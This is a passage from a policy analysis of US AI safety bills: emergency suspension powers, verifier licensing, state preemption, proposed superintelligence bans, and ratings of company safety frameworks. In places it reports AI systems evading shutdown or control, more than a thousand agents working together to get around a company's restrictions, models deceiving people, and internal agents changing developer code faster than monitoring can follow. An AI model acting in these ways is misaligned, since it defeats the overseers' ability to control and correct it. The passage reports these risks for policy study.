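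Verifiers must report at least every six months and cover internal use as well as released models. They must also show that they are independent of the AI industry. If a model they approved later proves inadequately protected, they lose their licence unless they had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This risk gives them a strong reason to be candid, and perhaps their main one, because the bill shields them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, letting victims sue only for death or serious injury caused by a verifier's wilful misconduct.

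The licensing test may be too strict to work. Before granting a licence, the under secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is aligned, so a cautious official might license no one. If so, the duty to hire a verifier would never take effect, because it begins only after the first licence is granted.

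### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike a Homeland Security order under the AI Kill Switch Act, this would not require a prior incident. For example, the secretary could act if government testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

The word "imminent" may add very little. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Under a literal reading, a risk is present as soon as that chance exists, even if the harm is years away. A company would argue that Congress must have meant the word to add something, and a judge might agree. Congress could remove the ambiguity by requiring that the harm itself be likely within a stated period.

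An order could cover all or part of a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary could limit it to certain users or functions, or lift it for copies with specified safeguards. For example, an order in June could have suspended only Fable's coding functions. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and, by default, to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model into a new one.

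The secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before that, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explained in writing why there was no time. If the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The order would lapse by 15 April unless a final order replaced it.

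A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, and it lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding on current facts for each renewal. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed.

Developers would have the least protection at the start of a suspension, because no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a judge might never consider whether the evidence had justified it. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted about eighteen days, so a suspension of that length could begin and end without a court reviewing its merits. The developer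 would get a hearing at which the secretary bore the burden of proof, but the secretary or an officer the secretary chose would run it. Letting a judge review the provisional order while it stayed in force would do little to reduce safety.

Once an order is final, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which must treat the case as urgent. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

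The bill doesn't require developers to build or test a shutdown capability in advance. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not unrelated people running open weights they had already downloaded.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export law on that ground, but they could still cite another, such as foreign policy or a smaller danger. The June letter gave no reason, so Anthropic would first have had to prove what the reason was.

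### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Three senators have been negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their plan would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and they could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model.

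The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials could then check a developer's precautions before a disaster, rather than waiting for a court to review them afterwards.

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, also raised concerns in September, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). By mid-month the senators had not published any text or settled how much power the government would have.

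Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act became public on 16 October, when Politico reported that the company had been circulating it in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's casualty and damage thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

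Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend the model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. They would be registered with the department and paid by the companies they assess.

The draft turns a policy paper that Anthropic published in June into statutory text. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the paper's rules would cover only developers of very large models, and only those whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A laboratory with no sales but a research budget that large would therefore have the full set of duties, which it would avoid under the FRONTIER Act.

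| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Senate talks, September 2026 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or evading control | Catastrophic risks, not yet defined | Same figures, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or evading control |
| How imminent | "Present or impending" | Not settled | Foreseeable and imminent |
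| Who decides | Commerce secretary | The government, subject to challenge in court | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| How fast | Immediately if there is no time for notice | Not settled | When the judge rules |
| What the government can halt | Development, release or internal use | Release | Release or use |
| For how long | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Not settled | No period reported |
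| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws, extent not settled | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

### The thresholds and who wrote the draft

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes complaints that 50 casualties or $1 billion is a high threshold and that Anthropic would be subject to the rules it drafted. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* says no publicly known AI incident has come near those figures.

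The power could still have been useful, because the test is the size of the risk, not the damage already done. But it would be difficult to prove so large a risk from a minor break-in. SB 53 uses the same figures, mainly to determine what a company must assess and disclose. In a suspension power they determine what the government may stop, so an error in either direction would do far more harm. The complaint applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures.

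Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The differences between the two support his comparison. As reported, the proposal covers biological weapons but not chemical or nuclear ones, and it only requires evaluators to register, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require them to obtain a licence that could be revoked.

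The judge's role may also be a weakness, though this is less clear. A judge has no stake in a quarrel between the White House and a company, and federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But the judge might have to assess disputed technical evidence overnight, some of it classified. A short-term order from the secretary, followed by a judge's review within days, would keep most of the speed and independence.

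Anthropic's draft deserves a close reading because the company was subject to the June suspension and the draft would bar every other federal official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced three months earlier, contains a similar restriction, so the idea is not only a way for Anthropic to protect itself. Anthropic's spokesperson called the policies "sensible" and said the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models".

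### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" apparently does not exempt laws already in force. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal rules instead.

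The clause covers all AI developers, but the bill's duties apply only to those above 10^26 operations. A state therefore couldn't require the developer of a smaller, specialised biological model to make safety disclosures about catastrophic risk, even though the federal law wouldn't require them either.

Some state rules would probably survive. California's whistleblower protections are outside the three areas, and the FRONTIER Act has no such protections itself. A requirement to be able to shut a model down is also outside them, so the bill's wording would still allow California to pass the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, though a developer might argue that it conflicted with the federal scheme.

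The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the provision, predicting that the technology industry would use the provision in court to strike down state measures (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

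The FRONTIER Act's clause covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. Even so, at a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind that state's failed safety bill, criticised the act for a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His worry about outdated rules applies more strongly to a permanent clause. But he also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is close to the sponsors' argument.

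Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same audience that inconsistent state requirements burden small businesses most. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general.

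The argument that a federal law would make the rules uniform is weaker for frontier models, because the three state laws are nearly identical and place their main duties on large companies. A better argument for a federal law is that no state can suspend a model nationwide or easily use classified evidence.

### The November revision and the new Congress

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor" preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems do much of the work of building new models (recursive self-improvement), as Lau and colleagues report from Politico. These duties could matter most before release, since a company can use one unreleased model to build another. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

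A federal floor needs a rule for comparing state laws with it. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, which is weaker than the 72-hour deadline in the FRONTIER Act as introduced, but it also protects whistleblowers, which the act does not. If courts compared the two laws provision by provision, California would lose its deadline and keep its whistleblower rules. If they compared each law as a whole, they would have to decide whether the deadline or the whistleblower protections matter more. The revised bill should say which method applies. Otherwise, companies and states will spend years litigating the question.

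Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December. By 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. A revised FRONTIER Act will probably have to start again in the new Congress in January.

Trahan's version would start in a friendlier House, because Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the November midterm elections. They also won a 56-seat majority in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choices. Democrats can pass the bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they are four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. They would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and neither majority is close to two-thirds. Floor preemption, which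 lets states set stricter rules than the federal ones, may make Republican votes harder to win, because the White House has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its three leaders is Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act. Its members plan to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority over the subject.

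## Bills to license or ban superintelligent AI, 2025 and 2026

The FRONTIER Act would let developers release a model unless an official suspended it after finding an imminent danger. Other bills would bar the most capable models until the government had examined or approved them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who outlined a licensing scheme in 2023, introduced one such bill in September 2025. A year later Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. Neither bill has become law.

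### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), Hawley and Blumenthal's bill S. 2938, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department within 90 days of enactment. Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 operations for commercial use would have to take part, starting when the developer takes steps to begin training. The energy secretary could ask for the model's code, training data, weights and design details. Testers would attack the model at least as skilfully as real misusers could, and give the developer a report.

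Nobody could release a covered model, even as open weights, without meeting these duties. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek at most $1 million for an entire violation.

The bill falls short of licensing because a model would not have to pass the tests to be released. A developer that had cooperated fully could release a model the day after testers found that it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. However, the bill doesn't define participation or set a deadline for finishing the tests, so an official who kept asking for more material might delay a release for months. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to grow into active regulation, and points out that the bill provides no new funding.

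In its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that warns against building superintelligence, welcomes the disclosure before release because the government would learn almost everything about the most advanced systems. The secretary could also demand the weights of a model that a company used only internally, a power that no state law grants. But the department might then hold copies of several companies' best models, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them.

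The bill leaves licensing to a later Congress. Within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend a plan for permanent federal oversight, including licensing requirements and continuous monitoring of AI hardware, and then update it every year. The programme would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

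### Any of seven conditions, or all of three

The programme would estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss-of-control scenarios, defined as any of seven types of behaviour. These include subverting a shutdown mechanism, pursuing goals that the designers did not intend, deviating from an operator's rules and operating beyond the intended scope. The definition is broad enough to cover minor failures, such as a shop's chatbot offering a customer an unauthorised refund.

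Stix and colleagues quote this definition in their review and warn that, without an agreed definition, people may "cry wolf" over minor events and make the real threat seem speculative. The broad wording would do limited harm in S. 2938, where it mainly guides what testers look for, but similar wording in the AI Kill Switch Act could trigger a shutdown order.

The bill defines superintelligence much more narrowly. A system must have all three of these characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

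- it can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, pursuing broad objectives;
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- it could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly circumvent human control, which would pose unprecedented risks to humanity.

An autonomous agent that worked for weeks but only on software would not qualify as superintelligent under S. 2938, and neither would a highly capable advisory system that could not act for long on its own or modify itself. The bill does not prohibit systems that have all three characteristics, so misclassifying a system would affect the advice to Congress but not the developer's right to proceed.

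### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, citing the attack on Hugging Face. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains. Their later announcement, reproduced by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across "most domains". Merely equalling people in law, programming and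 translation might have been enough for a model to meet the earlier definition, but would not be enough to meet the later one.

Both versions have an alternative test, which a system meets if it is capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. In the introduced bill, a system also meets this test if it is capable of destroying humanity. Because meeting either test is enough, a system that was poor at most human work but exceptionally good at hacking and weapons design could be illegal.

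The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding such a system.

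The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists continued operation after an attempted shutdown among the criteria for superintelligence, while HK01 treats evading shutdown as a precursor. The prohibition applies either way, but the remedy could differ. The sponsors want the government to supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but for dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown, they want it to supervise only their removal.

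The word "ability" could also make a bill's scope unclear. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model can keep running whatever the developer does, even if the model does nothing to resist shutdown. These copies would not fall under a rule limited to models that actively defeat a shutdown command, but they might fall under one covering any system that can continue operating.

### The pause and the new department

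A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, and development of advanced AI would stop until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The Standard reports that the pause would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the department's secretary would adjust each year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.

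This threshold is a tenth of the one in S. 2938 and matches the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The pause could therefore affect far more companies than the few developing the most advanced models. Casar correctly told reporters that it would not stop all AI development, since work on smaller models could continue. But a ban on modification, read literally, would also stop a developer from retraining a released model that had begun helping people to make weapons. An exception for safety repairs would solve this.

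The pause has no fixed end date. After Biden's 2023 order, the Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a rule on company reports, and never finished it. Creating a department and writing rules for training and release would probably take longer. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly with weak rules.

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

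Company decision-makers and people acting outside any company could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could forfeit assets and face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. These penalties would matter even to a company that could easily pay a fine of $1 million a day.

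### Proposals not yet introduced, and the bill's prospects

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the ban, plans a separate Human Control Over AI Act. Crowell & Moring, citing news reports, says the act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. It would also make it a crime to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations, and penalise company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's Democratic senator-elect, has published a framework that would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and create an independent safety agency. As of mid-November 2026, neither man had introduced a bill.

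In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely become law.

The Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee in November. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce it in the House, wants the pause and the ban to be her party's top priority on the first day of the new Congress. But President Trump could veto the bill, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

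### Whether anyone could measure superintelligence

| Text | What counts | How many conditions |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, 2025 | Long autonomous operation; matching or exceeding people in most domains; possible self-modification that escapes control | All three |
| Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Matching or exceeding people across a broad range of domains; or being able to disempower humanity | Either |
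| Sanders-Casar bill, as introduced | Exceeding people across most domains; or being able to destroy or disempower humanity | Either |

None of these definitions specifies which people to compare a system with. A leading chatbot may already outperform the average adult on written tests in most academic subjects, but it doesn't outperform the best specialist in every field. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, avoids this problem by requiring a system to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". But a regulator who waited for a system to meet that standard could be too late to prevent the danger.

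Whether a system could disempower humanity is even harder to determine, because nobody can safely test this directly. Officials would have to infer it from narrower tests of hacking, persuasion and weapons knowledge. They would also have to decide whether to evaluate one copy of a model or thousands working together. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and testing a single agent might not have revealed this ability.

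A model might meet this test before it surpassed people in most fields. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, believes a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government, and might succeed, as early as 2027. If he is right, the ban could apply to some of the next models that companies train. But this is one expert's forecast, and a department would need test results before acting on such a claim.

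The precursors are easier to measure, and some existing models probably have them. Some of the agents in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Many chatbots can deceive a person if a user tells them to. If one precursor is enough, the bill could ban products already on sale unless their developers removed that ability. Removing it may be impossible without losing something useful, because a model that finds software flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker.

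A regulator can't test a system before it is trained. Officials would have only the developer's plan, the amount of compute and the results from earlier models, all of which predict abilities imperfectly. Tests at intervals during training would help, and would also give prosecutors better evidence of recklessness, because a company that continued after an alarming result could hardly claim to be surprised.

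### Who would have to prove what

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both place the burden of proof on officials, so a model stays available if the evidence is unclear.

The Sanders-Casar bill would put the burden of proof on the developer, which would need authorisation before training and approval before release. Without evidence of safety, the model would stay off the market. Superintelligence itself would be banned regardless of such evidence unless Congress changed the law. S. 2938 would put a narrower burden on the developer, which would have to disclose what it knew but would not have to show that the model was safe.

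Casar told reporters that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Drug regulation supports his point, because a manufacturer must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. But a drug company can begin with a few volunteers and stop if they fall ill, whereas AI developers have no accepted test for alignment. Approval would therefore depend on how much risk officials would tolerate. The department would set that standard, one of the most important parts of the law, after the bill had passed.

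### The case for a ban and the objections

Supporters argue that a mistake with superintelligence could be permanent, so governments can't wait for a disaster before regulating. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of current development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders's office also argues that AI companies have already accepted the principle. Its *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which halted training of the research model behind most of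 the July attack, though only after the attack.

The objection about foreign competition is serious. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) says an earlier Sanders proposal for a moratorium on new data centres would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage. Casar answers, in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, that the United States should seek international agreements as it did during the Cold War. The bill would make this official policy and back it with export controls. But the American pause would apply even if no other country agreed to one, and inspectors would find it harder to verify what a data centre is training than to count missiles. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which takes the danger seriously, wants an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, but called for "a more measured approach" than the Sanders-Casar bill.

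Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* paraphrases the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply to the complaint that the definition is vague: laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. That is a good defence of a licensing rule, because a company can ask the regulator before it acts. It is a weaker defence of a crime that carries 20 years in prison, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't make clear what they forbid. The complaint mostly doesn't apply to the pause, because the pause relies on a compute threshold.

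A ban would also sacrifice some of AI's benefits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that an AI system able to design a deadly virus might also help to design a universal vaccine. Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs, and the pause would not cover many specialised biological models, which often need far less than 10^25 operations. The ban on precursors might still cover a model whose knowledge of viruses also helped with weapons. Supporters can reply that a delayed vaccine is a smaller loss than extinction, though the comparison depends on how likely extinction is.

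Both sides fear a concentration of power. Reason argues that giving the government control of AI is dangerous, and a department that approved every advanced model could favour friendly companies or punish critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, fears that if companies managed to control superintelligence, it would obey "a tiny handful of people". A ban that applied to everyone, including the government, would address Kokotajlo's concern but do less about Reason's, because the department would still decide who could build the most powerful models that remained legal.

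## Severe risks that critics say the laws leave out

Much of the criticism of enacted AI laws starts from the fact that they mostly let developers decide how much risk to take. The Sanders-Casar bill would give that decision to officials.

### No standard of alignment or acceptable risk

California's SB 53, which is in force, requires large developers to write and follow their own frontier AI frameworks. Similar duties begin in New York in January 2027 and in Illinois a year later. None of the three laws sets a maximum acceptable chance of disaster, or a minimum for how reliably a model must do what its developer intends, as a condition of release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that the frameworks are too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

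The wording of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), supports the critics. It refers to danger thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the company chooses them. The company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes a justification, but the act doesn't specify what would make a justification inadequate.

Anthropic made the best-known rewrite on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind. The old version promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new version drops the implied promise to pause. It also turns some future safeguards, such as protecting weights from theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards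 only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on its models' overall risk and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the hardest requirements alone. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also changed the policy because it discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. They disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. This is a fair defence of Anthropic, but it is also an argument against relying on company frameworks, since Anthropic itself says competition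 limits what it can promise.

The change may not have affected the document that California can enforce, because Anthropic had already published a separate framework to meet its legal duties. But SB 53 would have allowed the same change to that framework, and Anthropic's long public explanation would probably have satisfied the law's requirement to justify changes.

States have a legal reason to avoid setting an alignment standard. The law firm Akerman notes that American courts are more lenient towards rules that make companies disclose facts than towards rules that make them take sides on a contested question. A state that defined an "aligned" model would have to specify whose values the model should follow. Developers could then argue, as Elon Musk's xAI did against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, that the state was imposing a political position. That argument would be much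 weaker against a limit on how much help a model may give with a nerve agent, so the legal risk explains the lack of an alignment standard better than the lack of a limit on risk.

### Scores for the companies' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published their study in December 2025 and have updated it since. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised to publish one at a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

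Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Highest company score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
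| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The gap in governance is the hardest to excuse. Analysing risk may require methods that nobody has invented yet, but banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and most AI companies' frameworks mention neither. Among the measures for reducing risks, those against loss of control scored lowest, with a median of 6 per cent, because companies tended to describe research plans instead of safeguards. No company stated its tolerance for risk as a combination of probability and severity, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

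Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study. Among other changes, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments, and Google DeepMind stopped naming the internal councils that oversee its framework. The researchers found no clear justification for the weaker wording. SB 53, which took effect later, would now require a large developer to publish a justification for any material change, which is a modest improvement.

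The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. They also don't measure whether a commitment is any good, so a company could earn credit for having a biological weapons threshold even if it was far too high. Scoring requires judgement, although the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for a policy it has since replaced.

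A later rating gives similar results. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. The best grade for safety frameworks was Anthropic's B-, followed by OpenAI's C+. On "existential safety", meaning plans to prevent AI from destroying or permanently disempowering humanity, no company got higher than a D+ in the results table, and six failed. The agreement between the two ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index uses the same four headings as SaferAI to assess frameworks. The institute is also a campaigning organisation, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

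### Fifty casualties and human extinction

Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues warn that AI developers may not get that chance, because some harms could be global or irreversible. Stix and colleagues give human extinction its own category on their scale of loss of control, but the three state laws don't distinguish it from smaller catastrophes. A risk of 60 serious injuries and a risk of eight billion deaths both exceed the laws' threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so both trigger the same duties.

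SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk, a wording that could exclude the worse of two risks. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 60 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 for the accident and 800,000 for extinction. A lawyer could still call the accident risk material and the extinction risk too remote to count.

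The laws don't depend on punishing a company after a catastrophe. A developer breaks SB 53 by failing to publish its framework or by ignoring it, and the attorney general can sue long before anyone is hurt. The fines in these laws are small, however, and fines imposed after extinction would deter nobody. A low harm threshold also covers every larger disaster, so raising it would only narrow the law. Some companies define severe harm much more narrowly than the laws do. The version of OpenAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues read defined it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The more serious weakness is that a developer's duties don't increase with the size of the possible harm. SB 53 allows but doesn't require a company to set several tiers of danger, each with stricter safeguards.

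### Dangers during training and internal use

Many duties begin when a developer releases a model, and lawyers dispute how far the EU's rules apply before then. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk of losing control is especially acute inside the company, where an agent may be able to change the developer's code and perhaps the systems that train and test its successors. The developer could lose control gradually, without any single failure that would count as an incident.

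One analysis used public documents to model a typical AI company and looked for gaps in its chain of command. The documents described monitoring and access controls in some detail, but they didn't say who could pause or restrict a model used internally, who assessed catastrophic risk or who reported incidents. They identified someone with authority to expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody with authority to reduce it. In the modeled scenario, monitoring could lag behind an agent's actions by 30 minutes, by which time the agent might have made hundreds of changes.

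SB 53 covers some of the risks of using models in-house. A large developer must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house, but the act doesn't define that word or require any tests during training. Developers normally send the state summaries of internal risk only every three months, so an AI agent could operate for most of that time before officials learned of the danger. The Future of Life Institute has advised OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use begins.

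Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic company and accept that real companies may have assigned these responsibilities without saying so publicly. A company might also have good security reasons to keep names and procedures private, but it could still tell a regulator in confidence who has the authority to stop a model.

### Models that improve their successors

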